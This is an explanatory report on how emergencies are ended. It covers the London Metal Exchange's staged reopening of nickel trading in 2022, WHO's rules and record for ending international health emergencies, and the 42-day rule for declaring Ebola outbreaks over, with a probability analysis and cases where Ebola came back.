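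Nickel reopened at 8 a.m. on Wednesday 16 March, after half an hour in which members could enter orders. The opening price was $45,590, the lower limit. A system error then allowed a few trades below that limit, according to LME's *Nickel Trading Update* (2022). LME suspended nickel on its electronic platform and cancelled those trades, but let trades at the limit stand. Members could still trade by telephone or on the Ring, LME's trading floor. Electronic trading resumed at 2 p.m., as LME announced in a second notice.

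New York's exchanges and brokers had looked for faults over a weekend, before any customer's money was at risk, while the LME found its fault only when handling real orders. The nickel halt also included a weekend, but the LME did not publish the detailed arrangements until the following Monday, and it set a deadline of 2 p.m. on Tuesday, 18 hours before trading began, for confirming the exact nickel limits. Other metals had traded under new limits since Tuesday morning, but those limits were wider, at 15 per cent, so prices were less likely to reach them.

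Any tests the LME ran beforehand did not prevent the fault. A rehearsal in which members sent orders beyond the limit might have revealed it. The damage was small because the exchange noticed quickly and had other venues open, but the fault was in a safeguard meant to reassure traders after a chaotic week.

### Four days at the limit

The LME widened the daily price limit for nickel on each of the next three trading days. The LME's *Changes to Daily Price Limits for Nickel* (2022) raised it to 8 per cent for 17 March and switched off some automated types of order. The limit rose to 12 per cent from 18 March and to 15 per cent, the limit already in force for other metals, from Monday 21 March.

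| Date in 2022 | Daily limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | 5% | Opened at the lower limit, $45,590; electronic trading stopped until 2 p.m. |
| 17 March | 8% | At the lower limit, about $41,945, by 8:46 a.m. |
| 18 March | 12% | Fell to the lower limit |
| 21 March | 15% | Fell to the lower limit |

The price for 17 March comes from S&P Global (2022). The platform again let through a few trades outside the limit that day, and the LME cancelled them.

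LME had said that it expected to reach 15 per cent as the market returned to normal. In fact it widened the limit while the price was still falling to the limit every day. This was probably the better choice. Once a price is stuck at its lower limit, buyers have reason to wait for a cheaper price the next day, and sellers may find nobody to trade with. If nickel had closed at its lower limit on all four days, it would have fallen by about 35 per cent in total:

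0.95 × 0.92 × 0.88 × 0.85 = 0.654.

The London Metal Exchange (LME) widened its daily price limit in steps. Falls of the full limit at each step would have taken nickel from about $48,000 a tonne to about $31,400, close to its price before the squeeze. With a fixed limit of 5 per cent, the same fall would have taken nine trading days. US reopening auctions widen their price collars by formula, but the LME decided each step itself and announced it the day before.

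The slow fall gave traders who were losing money more time to find cash for margin, but it left metal companies without a reliable price. Many contracts outside the exchange use LME's daily prices. If nickel hit its limit while LME was setting a price, LME would use the next available price instead. LME declared such a disruption to the closing price on 18 March, in *Disruption Event* (2022), and another on 21 March.

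Nickel trading hours remained restricted after the 15 per cent limit was reached. Before the crisis, electronic trading had begun at 1 a.m. London time to serve Asia, and the price had doubled in those early hours on 8 March 2022. The LME reopened nickel with an 8 a.m. start and did not restore trading in Asian hours until March 2023.

### Who answers for a halt

Official criticism of the London Metal Exchange (LME) mostly concerns the halt and the events before it. In March 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the LME £9,245,900, reduced from £13,208,400 because the exchange settled. This was the FCA's first enforcement action against a UK exchange. The FCA found that the LME had not trained its overnight staff to recognise when genuine trades were making the market disorderly, or to alert senior managers. The period under review ended when trading was suspended at 8:15 a.m.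 on 8 March 2022, so the fine did not cover the faulty reopening.

LME also commissioned an independent review from the consultancy Oliver Wyman, published in January 2023. Home (2023) reported for Reuters that the review placed four large holders of short positions and one financial firm on the other side at the centre of the crisis. A fund managers' association said the review confirmed that LME had lacked the systems and controls to manage the crisis, according to Euronews (2023). But Katten's *The Unprecedented Events of March* notes that the review covered events up to the suspension and gave no opinion on whether suspending the market was right.

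The hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street went to court over money they lost from the cancelled trades. Elliott put its lost profits at $456 million, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Court of Appeal finds for London Metal Exchange*. Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024) explains that UK law protects an exchange from claims for damages over its regulatory functions, except claims under the Human Rights Act. The two firms therefore asked for judicial review, in which a court decides whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one available.

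The High Court dismissed their claims in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal rejected Elliott's appeal in October 2024. Elliott had argued that the cancellation interfered with its property. According to Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*, the appeal judges accepted that its trades were property but held that Elliott's rights had always been subject to LME's power to cancel. The judges also ruled that the law required LME to have that power for extreme price moves, City AM's *Elliott’s appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed* reported.

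A good argument for this protection is that if the LME's managers had faced $12 billion in claims on the morning of 8 March, they might have left the market open while its members defaulted. But the protection also lets an exchange make a costly mistake and leave others to pay for it. The FCA's fine compensated nobody, and at about $12 million it was less than 3 per cent of what Elliott alone said it had lost.

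The courts ruled on the cancelled trades, not on how the LME reopened the market. But the legal protection covers an exchange's regulatory functions generally, so it would probably also be an obstacle for a trader who lost money because of a late or badly run reopening. An English restaurant owner, by contrast, can claim compensation for an unjustified emergency notice.

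## How the World Health Organization ends an international health emergency

The exchanges in New York and London reopened within days, partly because their operators lost business while trading was shut. The WHO director-general, who can end an international health emergency, has much less reason to hurry. The emergencies that have ended lasted between nine months and more than three years, and the one for polio has been in effect since 2014.

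The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, decides when a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) ends. A PHEIC is WHO's formal alert about a disease or similar hazard. The alert does not close anything by itself; the Director-General issues advice with it, and governments choose whether to follow it. Some impose stricter measures than WHO wants. In *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), WHO declared an emergency over an outbreak in central Africa and told countries elsewhere to keep their borders open, because closures push travellers towards unmonitored crossings.

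The emergency alert stays in force until the Director-General ends it, but the accompanying advice expires after three months unless the Director-General renews it.

### One test for starting and ending

The International Health Regulations, a treaty among nearly all the world's states, define a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) as an extraordinary event that poses a health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. This definition is in the current text, given in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

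An Emergency Committee of experts advises the Director-General on whether an event meets or still meets this definition, and on what recommendations to issue. The Director-General chooses the members, mostly from a standing roster, sends them the agenda and the evidence, and makes the final decision. In July 2022, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Director-General since 2017, declared an emergency over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, although the committee could not agree that he should.

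An emergency ends when the Director-General considers that it "no longer meets the relevant definition"; the Regulations contain no separate test for ending one. He must consult the affected states and weigh their information, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence and the risks to health and international traffic. To declare an emergency, he weighs the same factors plus a questionnaire that helps governments decide whether to notify WHO of a new event. The Regulations set no number of cases or quiet weeks for ending an emergency, and no standard of proof.

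The Director-General has to go through the committee procedure to end an emergency, but declaring one can be quicker. If the affected states agree with him, he can declare first and ask the committee afterwards what advice to issue. Tedros did this over Ebola on 17 May 2026, and WHO (2026) called it the first declaration made before a committee had met.

A government whose territory the event has reached may propose ending the emergency and argue for this before the committee. Other governments do not have this right under the Regulations, even if they are losing trade or tourists because of the emergency.

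WHO's member states adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations on 1 June 2024, and these took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. The older text said only that the Director-General should take a decision when he considered that an emergency had ended. The amendments specify that an emergency ends when the event no longer meets the definition of an emergency, and they list what he must consider in deciding this. Committees were already working in much this way.

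The amendments also created a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency". This is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and seriously disrupting society or the economy, or is at high risk of doing so. It must also require rapid international action involving whole governments and societies. WHO decided that the 2026 Ebola outbreak did not qualify.

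### How the advice expires

A PHEIC comes with temporary recommendations, for example that an affected country screen departing passengers and that other countries not restrict trade. Each set expires automatically after three months, and the Director-General may renew or change it for up to three months at a time.

WHO has not always issued a new set of recommendations by the time the previous set was due to expire. The table compares when recent sets were due to expire with when WHO issued the next one. The mpox dates come from WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024*.

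| Emergency | Set issued | Three months later | Next set issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2023 | 30 April 2023 | 5 May 2023 |
| Mpox | 19 August 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 18 November 2024 |
| Mpox | 18 November 2024 | 18 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 |
| Mpox | 27 February 2025 | 27 May 2025 | 9 June 2025 |
| Ebola | 22 May 2026 | 22 August 2026 | 24 August 2026 |
| Ebola | 24 August 2026 | 24 November 2026 | 25 November 2026 |

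Five of the six replacement sets of recommendations came between one and 13 days late. The Director-General may have covered some of the gaps by extending the old set. If he did not, countries had no current advice on how to respond to the emergency during those days. The gaps probably did little harm, because the recommendations are not binding and a health ministry is unlikely to stop screening travellers over a missed date. The alert continued through every gap because it has no expiry date.

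The Regulations also bar temporary recommendations from continuing beyond the second World Health Assembly (the annual meeting of WHO's member states) after the declaration. For COVID-19 that was the assembly of May 2021, yet Tedros issued new sets of recommendations in January and May 2023. The text permits this only if a new set does not count as a continuation of the old one, or if each finding that the emergency persists restarts the count of assemblies. Either reading leaves the limit with very little effect.

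For a lasting risk, the Director-General can issue standing recommendations, which are also non-binding but do not lapse after three months. He must first ask a Review Committee for its advice. The committee decides by majority vote, and members who disagree can put their reasons in its report, whereas the Emergency Committee need only produce a brief summary of its discussions. Standing recommendations do not require a PHEIC, so WHO can use them to keep advice in force after one ends.

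### The nine emergencies

WHO has declared nine public health emergencies of international concern (PHEICs) since the International Health Regulations (2005) took effect in 2007. WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa (2014-2015) IHR Emergency Committee* and *Ebola Virus Disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* give the dates for the two earlier Ebola emergencies. The table counts completed months.

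| Emergency | Declared | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 | 15 months |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Open | More than 12 years |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | 19 months |
| Zika | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 | 9 months |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 | 11 months |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | 39 months |
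| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | 9 months |
| Mpox | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | 12 months |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | Open | 6 months by late November 2026 |

By 17 November 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had reported 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the newest emergency, an Ebola outbreak. Kenya and Nigeria had also had cases, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), which also gives the Congolese figures. The next day, on the committee's advice, Tedros determined that the emergency continued. A country's own outbreak can end before the international emergency does. Uganda's ended in August after 42 days without a new case, according to WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Uganda ends Ebola outbreak following completion of 42-day countdown* (2026).

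### How the COVID-19 emergency ended

The COVID-19 committee came close to recommending an end at its fourteenth meeting, on 27 January 2023. The Omicron variants then circulating caused severe illness less often than earlier variants had, but Tedros told the members that countries had reported more than 170,000 deaths in the previous eight weeks. The members advised that the emergency should continue, and Tedros acknowledged their view that the pandemic was "probably at a transition point", according to WHO's *Statement on the fourteenth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency* (2023).

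The members spent much of the discussion on the possible effects of ending the alert. They considered whether the world would then stop paying attention to COVID-19, and asked WHO to propose other ways of keeping attention on it, possibly including standing recommendations. They also asked for an assessment of how ending the alert would affect the authorisation of vaccines, tests and medicines, and encouraged WHO to add COVID-19 monitoring to its existing influenza network.

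These requests worked much like restart conditions, although nobody called them that. They could be met without any change in the hazard, as could the London Metal Exchange's criteria for reopening nickel trading.

At the fifteenth meeting, on 4 May, WHO's staff reported on how ending the COVID-19 emergency would affect access to vaccines, tests and medicines. Many vaccines and tests had reached poorer countries under an emergency use listing, WHO's procedure for assessing products that do not yet have full approval. WHO said the Director-General would keep this procedure open, so ending the emergency should not affect access to products already listed if manufacturers kept making them. Most COVID-19 medicines were already licensed for other diseases. COVAX, the programme that supplied vaccines to poorer countries, would keep providing funded doses throughout 2023.

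The committee's reports do not list lost funding among the members' worries, though it would be a natural one. The members came closest to raising it in May, when they urged governments and WHO's partners to commit "sustained attention and resources" to preparing for new threats.

By May, reported deaths, hospital admissions and intensive care admissions were falling, doctors had become better at treating patients, and the circulating variants did not appear to cause more severe illness. WHO attributed the lower risk mainly to immunity from infection and vaccination. Vaccination coverage, however, had barely changed since January. The share of health workers who had completed their first course was 89 per cent at both meetings, and coverage of older adults had risen from 81 to 82 per cent.

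The committee reviewed the three parts of the definition again. It acknowledged that the virus would keep circulating widely and evolving, and WHO still rated the global risk as high. The virus was still spreading internationally, so the second part still held. But the members found that COVID-19 was "no longer an unusual or unexpected event", so it failed the first part. An event must meet all three parts to qualify as an emergency, and Tedros ended the emergency on 5 May.

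Wide immunity and better treatment had made the disease less dangerous, so this reasoning did not rest only on people having got used to it. But the word "extraordinary" covers both changes, and the committee's report does not show how much weight each one carried.

The figures for deaths and hospital admissions had also become less reliable. In January, WHO staff expressed concern that countries' reporting of illness, hospital admissions, deaths and virus sequences had fallen substantially, and in May Tedros said that reporting had declined significantly. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from countries counting less. The conclusion was probably still right, because high immunity is a separate reason to expect fewer deaths, but the committee had less information about the hazard than earlier levels of reporting would have provided.

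The wait from January to May probably did little harm. People had already largely given up masks and distancing, as the committee noted in January, so the alert was no longer holding back much ordinary activity. The wait also gave WHO three months to find out whether ending the emergency would cut off supplies of vaccines and tests. But the Regulations do not treat an alert's usefulness as a reason to keep it. Under the current wording, the Director-General should end the emergency if the event stops meeting the definition, even if he fears that donors and governments will lose interest.

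WHO's advice to countries continued after the emergency ended. As he ended it, Tedros issued seven temporary recommendations, which the Regulations allow for preventing a recurrence or detecting it promptly. He asked countries to keep reporting deaths and variants and to continue lifting travel restrictions. These recommendations were valid until 4 August. According to WHO's *Review Committee regarding Standing Recommendations for COVID-19*, the committee that was to advise on standing recommendations first met on 27 July, eight days before the temporary ones expired. Tedros issued the standing recommendations that August.

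He did not set a re-closure trigger. The committee noted only that he could convene it again if the situation required.

### Mpox and polio

Tedros ended the first mpox emergency on 11 May 2023, six days after the one for COVID-19. He did so although countries were bracing for a possible rise in cases as festivals and other gatherings resumed, according to *WHO declares end to mpox public health emergency* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Fifteen months later, he declared another mpox emergency.

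The second mpox declaration is weak evidence that ending the first emergency was a mistake. The 2022 outbreak spread mainly outside Africa, in countries that had rarely seen the disease. The 2024 outbreak centred on the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbours, and CIDRAP's *WHO winds down mpox public health emergency* describes new patterns of transmission and new variants of the virus. No committee could have judged in May 2023 how a later variant would spread, though it could have known that mpox was still circulating in central Africa, where many countries had little access to vaccines. Ending the emergency made it easier for richer governments to ignore the disease there.

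The committee for the second mpox emergency reversed its advice within three months. On 5 June 2025 its members advised unanimously that mpox still met the criteria for an emergency, according to WHO's *Fourth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee*. On 4 September they advised that it did not. Tedros accepted this advice the next day, citing sustained declines (WHO, 2025). Cases had fallen in Congo, Burundi, Sierra Leone and Uganda, and scientists had learned more about how the virus spread and who became severely ill. Three more months of falling numbers were a sensible reason to change the advice, but WHO had not said in June how long a decline it wanted to see.

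The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, kept its own continental emergency for mpox in place after the WHO ended the international one, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Ends International Emergency Declaration for Mpox* (2025). Both agencies could have been right, because a disease can remain an emergency for the countries where it is spreading after it stops being an extraordinary risk to the rest of the world.

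The polio emergency has never ended. WHO declared it in May 2014 because the virus was crossing borders again and threatening a campaign to eradicate it. The committee has since met more than 40 times and has advised each time that the emergency continue. Its members have acknowledged concern about how long the emergency has lasted and have mentioned standing recommendations as a possible alternative.

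The argument for keeping the polio alert is that it supports eradication. A single traveller can carry the virus back to a country that had got rid of it, and WHO wants affected countries to vaccinate people before they travel abroad. But an event in its thirteenth year is hard to call extraordinary, and standing recommendations, which are meant for lasting risks like this one, could contain the same advice on vaccinating travellers. Officials seem to keep the alert mainly because they fear that ending it would slow the last stage of the campaign. The COVID-19 committee had a similar worry about losing attention.

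### Should WHO set exit criteria?

Critics say the decisions are inconsistent. In 2020, Lawrence Gostin, a health law scholar at Georgetown University, and colleagues compared the statements of past Emergency Committees and found that the committees had applied the three criteria unevenly. WHO ended the West African Ebola emergency in March 2016 while Guinea was still dealing with a new cluster of cases, but in eastern Congo it waited until the day after the government had declared the Ebola outbreak over. The earlier decision fits the Regulations better, because they define an emergency by its international risk, and a country can contain a small cluster without international help.

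A second complaint is that nothing pushes the WHO to end an emergency. Recommendations expire after three months, which helps a little because it gives the Director-General a reason to reconvene the committee regularly. But if the members are unsure, the emergency continues, so in practice those who want to end it bear the burden of proof. The polio committee has reviewed its emergency for years without bringing it any closer to an end.

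The definition also cannot measure progress. The 2026 Ebola outbreak met it in May with ten confirmed cases, and again in November with more than 11,000. If cases fell to 500, the outbreak might still meet it, and Congolese officials would have no way to tell how much more progress they needed to end the emergency.

Africa CDC is trying a different approach. Four months after it declared its own Ebola emergency, its expert group recommended keeping the emergency in place while tracking "clearly defined criteria for eventual de-escalation", according to allAfrica's *Ebola Response Shows Progress, but Outbreak Remains a Continental Emergency*. The group warned against treating a short decline as proof that transmission had stopped. It was also concerned that health workers were missing contacts of infected people and that around 60 per cent of reported deaths occurred outside treatment centres.

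Defenders of WHO's flexible test reply that fixed thresholds would not work across different diseases. Ten confirmed cases of Ebola justified an emergency in 2026, while COVID-19 was still killing thousands of people a week when its emergency ended. No threshold would have worked for Zika. WHO declared that emergency because it suspected that the virus was causing brain damage in newborns, and ended it once researchers had confirmed the link and the disease needed a long-term programme, even though Zika had not gone away. A threshold based on reported cases would also reward countries for testing less. As COVID-19 reporting declined, governments could have met such a threshold without any improvement in people's health.

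These are good arguments against one number for every disease, but much weaker ones against criteria for a particular emergency, which the committee could publish at its first or second meeting and revise as it learned more. For Ebola, it could use the share of deaths outside treatment centres, which indicates how many infections health workers are finding too late. In the three weeks before 17 November 2026, this share was 63 per cent (452 of 720 deaths). The committee would still have to judge whether the figures were reliable, but governments would know what it was looking for and could ask for an explanation if it departed from its criteria.

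WHO could also give the alert an expiry date, so that those who wanted to keep it would have to argue for it. A strict version would be risky. If the mpox alert had expired with the temporary recommendations, and nobody had extended them, the emergency would have ended by accident in February 2025 and again in May, while the committee still thought the alert was needed. A longer period, such as a year, with a few weeks' grace in case the committee met late, would avoid this.

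Another proposal is to create an intermediate alert below a PHEIC. The COVID-19 committee asked WHO to consider one in January 2020, when its members were divided over whether to declare an emergency. An intermediate alert would also let the Director-General end an emergency in stages, by lowering the alert before removing it. The 2024 amendments instead added a level above the PHEIC, called a pandemic emergency. In a future pandemic, the Director-General could end the pandemic emergency and leave the PHEIC in place, but there is no similar step for a smaller outbreak like mpox.

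Standing recommendations fill part of this gap by keeping advice in force. WHO extended those for mpox when it ended the second emergency, according to *WHO ends Public Health Emergency of International Concern for mpox* (2025), a notice from the medical and security company International SOS. These recommendations do not show the public how serious the risk is. An intermediate alert would, but it would give committees another boundary to argue over. Governments might also close their borders in response to it, as some already do in response to the higher alert.

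## Declaring an Ebola outbreak over: the 42-day rule

WHO declares an Ebola outbreak in one country over after 42 days without a new case, but it has no fixed waiting period for ending an international emergency. WHO (2014) explained the 42-day figure when Nigeria's outbreak ended. Ebola's incubation period, the time between infection and the first symptoms, lasts at most 21 days, and the rule requires twice that.

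The 42-day count starts from the last known opportunity for the virus to spread, and restarts if a new case appears. WHO's *Surveillance strategy during Phase 3 of the Ebola response* (2015), guidance for the end of the West African epidemic, sets the starting point as the day the last patient leaves a treatment centre or, if the patient died, the day of burial. allAfrica's *Kenya Begins Countdown Towards End of Ebola After Last Patient Discharged* (2026) reports that Kenya's last patient went home on 11 November 2026, so the country can declare its outbreak over on 23 December if no new case appears.

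In October 2014 WHO made a subcommittee on surveillance, epidemiology and laboratory testing responsible for setting the date an outbreak ends. Besides a waiting period, its criteria required the last person with a high-risk exposure to complete 21 days of close medical monitoring and test negative. Governments also make their own declarations, and in Uganda in 2026 the government's date and WHO's were a month apart.

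The 42-day wait prevented a premature declaration in eastern Congo in 2020. A small cluster of cases appeared before WHO could declare the outbreak over (Healio, *WHO declares end of the second largest Ebola outbreak in history*, 2020). The last new case came on 27 April. Congo's health minister declared the outbreak over on 25 June, more than 42 days after the last patient had tested negative twice and left care (WHO, 2020).

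### What 42 quiet days prove

Anyone infected by the last known patient should fall ill within 21 days. If health workers miss that person, they should get a second chance in the following weeks, when anyone he or she infected falls ill. According to *Estimation of end-of-outbreak probabilities*, the reason for the rule is that health workers are unlikely to miss two successive generations of cases.

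Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this silence is worth. Let π be the chance, when the count starts, that a hidden chain of infection exists. Let d be the chance that health workers detect the chain in any one generation, and k the number of generations that pass without a detected case. A hidden chain escapes notice for all k generations with probability (1−d)^k, while silence is certain if no chain exists. The chance that a chain remains is therefore

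π(1−d)^k / [π(1−d)^k + 1 − π].

Suppose π is 20 per cent and a generation takes about two weeks, so 42 days cover three generations. If d is 0.6, the numerator is 0.2 × 0.4³ = 0.0128, and the remaining chance is 0.0128 / 0.8128, or about 1.6 per cent. If d is only 0.2, the numerator is 0.2 × 0.8³ = 0.1024, and the remaining chance is about 11 per cent.

| Chance of detection per generation (d) | Remaining chance if π = 20% | Remaining chance if π = 50% |
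|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 34% |
| 0.4 | 5% | 18% |
| 0.6 | 1.6% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The risk remaining after 42 days without a reported case can therefore vary widely, because weak surveillance is more likely to miss ongoing transmission. With d at 0.2, officials would have to wait about 13 generations, or half a year, to reduce the risk to the 1.6 per cent that good surveillance achieves in six weeks.

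Uneven surveillance leaves a higher risk than the average d suggests. Suppose a hidden chain is equally likely to be in a district where d is 0.9 or in one where it is 0.2. Using the average of 0.55 gives a risk of 2.2 per cent after three generations, but the true figure is about 6 per cent because a chain in the weaker district is likely to escape detection each time.

Nobody can measure d directly. The share of known contacts whom health workers visit is a rough guide, although a hidden chain may run through people not listed as contacts. By 16 July 2026 Uganda had followed up all 836 contacts in its outbreak. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where fighting restricts response teams' access, health workers saw 22,091 of 26,850 contacts (82 per cent) in the 24 hours to 26 August, according to WHO (2026). Six weeks without a detected case would therefore be stronger evidence that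 transmission had ended in Uganda than in Congo.

The formula also assumes that a hidden chain keeps producing detectable cases. It overstates the risk if the chain dies out by itself, as some do, and understates it if the virus survives in a person who has recovered. While the virus is dormant nobody falls ill, so d is zero and a π of 20 per cent stays at 20 per cent however long officials wait.

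### Testing the rule with models

Epidemiologists have tested the rule with models that estimate the chance of further cases in a particular outbreak. Djaafara, Imai and colleagues (2020), in *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak*, ran their model on simulated Ebola data. Their confidence that an outbreak was over depended most on the reproduction number (how many people each case infects on average), the share of cases reported, and the time from the last known patient's first symptoms to that patient's death or recovery. They concluded that 42 days is too short and that the rule is too sensitive to under-reporting.

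One proposal was for a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last known patient first had symptoms, followed by 90 days of enhanced surveillance before the official end. Counting from the first symptoms would remove an oddity in WHO's rule, which counts 42 days from the last patient's burial or recovery. If that patient dies and is buried ten days after falling ill, WHO's rule allows a declaration 52 days after symptoms began. If the patient recovers after 30 days, the wait is 72 days. A quick death therefore shortens the wait, although it doesn't make a missed case less likely. WHO's starting point also has a reason, since a patient may infect a nurse or a relative until the end of the illness.

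Counting 63 days from the start of the last patient's symptoms, as proposed, would lengthen the wait only when that patient's illness lasts less than three weeks. Uganda confirmed its last case by 21 June 2026 and discharged its last patient on 16 July. Sixty-three days from 21 June would have ended on 23 August, four days before WHO declared the outbreak over. The symptoms must have started before 21 June, so the proposed wait would have ended even earlier.

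In other models, too, the right wait depends on surveillance. *Real-time inference of the end of an outbreak* criticises the 42-day rule for ignoring the level of reporting, and describes simulations by Thompson and colleagues in which some infectious people are never reported. *Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data* examined a small Ebola outbreak at Likati, in Congo, where health workers had traced contacts intensively. It estimated that the outbreak was very probably over when officials declared it so, and suggested that a shorter wait might have been enough.

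Immediately before the second case in the Likati outbreak, the model gave a probability of 0.96 that the outbreak had already ended. For an outbreak of Nipah virus in Bangladesh, it gave 0.98 before another case occurred. According to the study, the further cases may have been unlikely events, or the model may have used the wrong assumptions about how many people each case infects and how quickly. Selection may also play a part, because an outbreak that stopped after one case would have had no second case to contradict the model's estimate. Still, two such misses in two outbreaks are a reason to distrust a model's probability when it is close to one.

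*Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration* describes a proposed alternative to the fixed rule, in which officials estimate the probability that a particular outbreak is over. This would let a country with excellent surveillance lift costly measures sooner. But anyone can check a count of 42 days, whereas a modelled probability depends on the reporting rate, which officials know least well where surveillance is poor. A government eager to reopen could also choose favourable assumptions. It would be safer to keep 42 days as a minimum and use models to decide when a country needs to wait longer.

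### Cases that came back

WHO declared that Ebola transmission had ended in Liberia in May 2015, but the virus resurfaced six weeks later. It returned again after a second declaration in September (Medical Xpress, *WHO declares Ebola outbreak over as Liberia gets all-clear*, 2016).

The first return probably came from a survivor rather than a missed chain of transmission. In its plan for the last phase of the epidemic, WHO attributed the new outbreak to virus that had probably persisted in a man who had recovered months earlier. The virus can remain in semen after it has left the blood, and a survivor can pass it on through sex. Better tracing of the last patients' contacts could not have revealed this source. Waiting the 63 days that Djaafara and colleagues proposed would not have revealed it either, because the new outbreak began about 84 days after the count had started.

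Sierra Leone had a new case in January 2016, and WHO (2016) declared that flare-up over on 17 March. The source of the case is less clear than in Liberia. When WHO ended the international emergency twelve days later, its experts found that the original chains of transmission had stopped in all three West African countries. They expected occasional clusters to continue as the virus died out in survivors, according to CIDRAP's *WHO declares end to Ebola public health emergency*. The 42-day rule could not have caught Sierra Leone's case if it came from a survivor, though better surveillance might have caught it if it came from a missed chain.

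Guinea's 2021 outbreak is the most extreme example. Healio's *Last Ebola patients discharged in DRC, Guinea* (2021) reported that the virus was genetically linked to the epidemic that had ended in 2016. A persistent infection in a survivor explains this link much better than an ordinary chain of infection, which would have had to pass unnoticed through roughly 120 generations. Even if health workers had only a 5 per cent chance of detecting each generation, the chance of missing them all would be about 0.2 per cent (0.95^120).

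No practical waiting period would have prevented that return. CIDRAP's *WHO declares end to DRC's 11th Ebola outbreak* reports that survivors may relapse or transmit the virus sexually for six months, but Guinea's interval was more than four years. Keeping emergency measures in place for that long would have placed a heavy burden on everyone to guard against a rare event in a few people. When WHO declared Liberia's third outbreak over in January 2016, it warned in the headline of *Latest Ebola outbreak over in Liberia* (2016) that new flare-ups were likely.

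The rule also cannot prevent a new introduction from another country or an infected animal. It tests whether known chains of transmission between people have stopped, and the flare-ups from survivors are weak evidence that this test fails.

### The next 90 days

WHO deals with dormant infections through surveillance after it declares an outbreak over. When Guinea's outbreak ended in December 2015, the country began 90 days of heightened surveillance to identify any new case before it could spread, according to WHO's *End of Ebola transmission in Guinea* (2015). Ebola returned to Liberia for the second time in November 2015, within 90 days of the September declaration.

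"Heightened" surveillance is more than routine but less than during an outbreak. Under WHO's 2015 guidance, health workers test living patients on broad grounds until the 42 days are over, including a sudden high fever with three common symptoms, such as headache, vomiting and tiredness. Afterwards, they test patients who have signs of bleeding and a fever that hasn't responded to the usual treatments, as well as anyone a doctor suspects has Ebola. Teams also stop searching communities and clinics for cases once active transmission has ended.

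The extra effort during the 90 days goes into testing the dead. Communities continue to report all deaths, and health workers swab stillborn babies and anyone aged five or over who died of an undetermined cause within 14 days of falling ill. WHO expected the three West African countries together to test about 5,000 dead people and 4,000 living patients a month. It accepted that health workers might miss a single new case at first, as long as they were very likely to notice a cluster or a death in the community. After the 90 days, the criteria for testing the dead also become narrower.

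WHO also told officials to investigate any district that stopped sending alerts. In a working system, people constantly report fevers and deaths that turn out to have other causes, so a halt in reports may mean that people have stopped looking for cases.

Under the guidance, survivors receive medical and social care rather than active surveillance, although they are the most likely source of a new outbreak. Investigators involve them only after a new case appears. Regular testing would find persistent infections more directly, but it could increase the stigma survivors already face and drive some away from care.

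The 90-day period had ended long before Ebola reappeared in Guinea in 2021, so detection depended on routine surveillance. The disease surfaced in late January, and the authorities declared an outbreak in February. According to VOA, the outbreak caused 16 confirmed cases, seven probable cases and 12 deaths, compared with more than 11,300 deaths in the earlier epidemic. Early detection and a quick response can keep a new outbreak small even though they cannot stop a dormant virus from reappearing.

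### Uganda in 2026

WHO most recently announced the end of a country's outbreak on 27 August 2026, in Uganda. Xinhua's *WHO, Africa CDC declare end of Ebola outbreak in Uganda* (2026) reports 20 confirmed cases, 15 imported from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and five acquired locally. France, which had one case, had also completed its 42 days by then.

Uganda's health ministry had declared the country free of Ebola a month earlier, on 28 July. It argued that all identified contacts had completed 21 days in quarantine and that surveillance had found no unexplained spread, according to PBS's *Uganda declares itself Ebola-free as Congo continues to struggle with the outbreak* (2026). MyJoyOnline's *Uganda declares end to Ebola outbreak* (2026) explains that 42 days had by then passed without a new locally acquired case. But an imported patient had remained in care until 16 July, and anyone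 infected that day could have fallen ill as late as 6 August. The declaration therefore came too early to rule out even one more generation of cases.

WHO counted the 42 days from the imported patient's discharge. It said in *Uganda begins countdown to end of Ebola outbreak* (2026) that any new imported case would reset the count to day zero. A country bordering an epidemic could therefore go months without completing the 42 days, even if it contained every imported case immediately. The strict count is still reasonable, because an imported patient can start a local chain of transmission just as a local patient can. Uganda adopted a six-month plan to maintain its surveillance.

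In October, two people who had passed through Uganda's Entebbe airport on the same day tested positive for Ebola, one in Kenya and one in Nigeria. The patient in Kenya had come from Congo. The patient in Nigeria was the wife of a Swiss diplomat, and Swiss authorities said she was believed to have caught the virus in Uganda. Uganda's health minister called this premature (Biryabarema, 2026, *Uganda imposes 21-day quarantine on citizens returning from Congo*). His ministry had said earlier that she appeared to have travelled to eastern Congo on business (allAfrica, 2026, *Uganda Restricts Transit for Travellers From DR Congo*).

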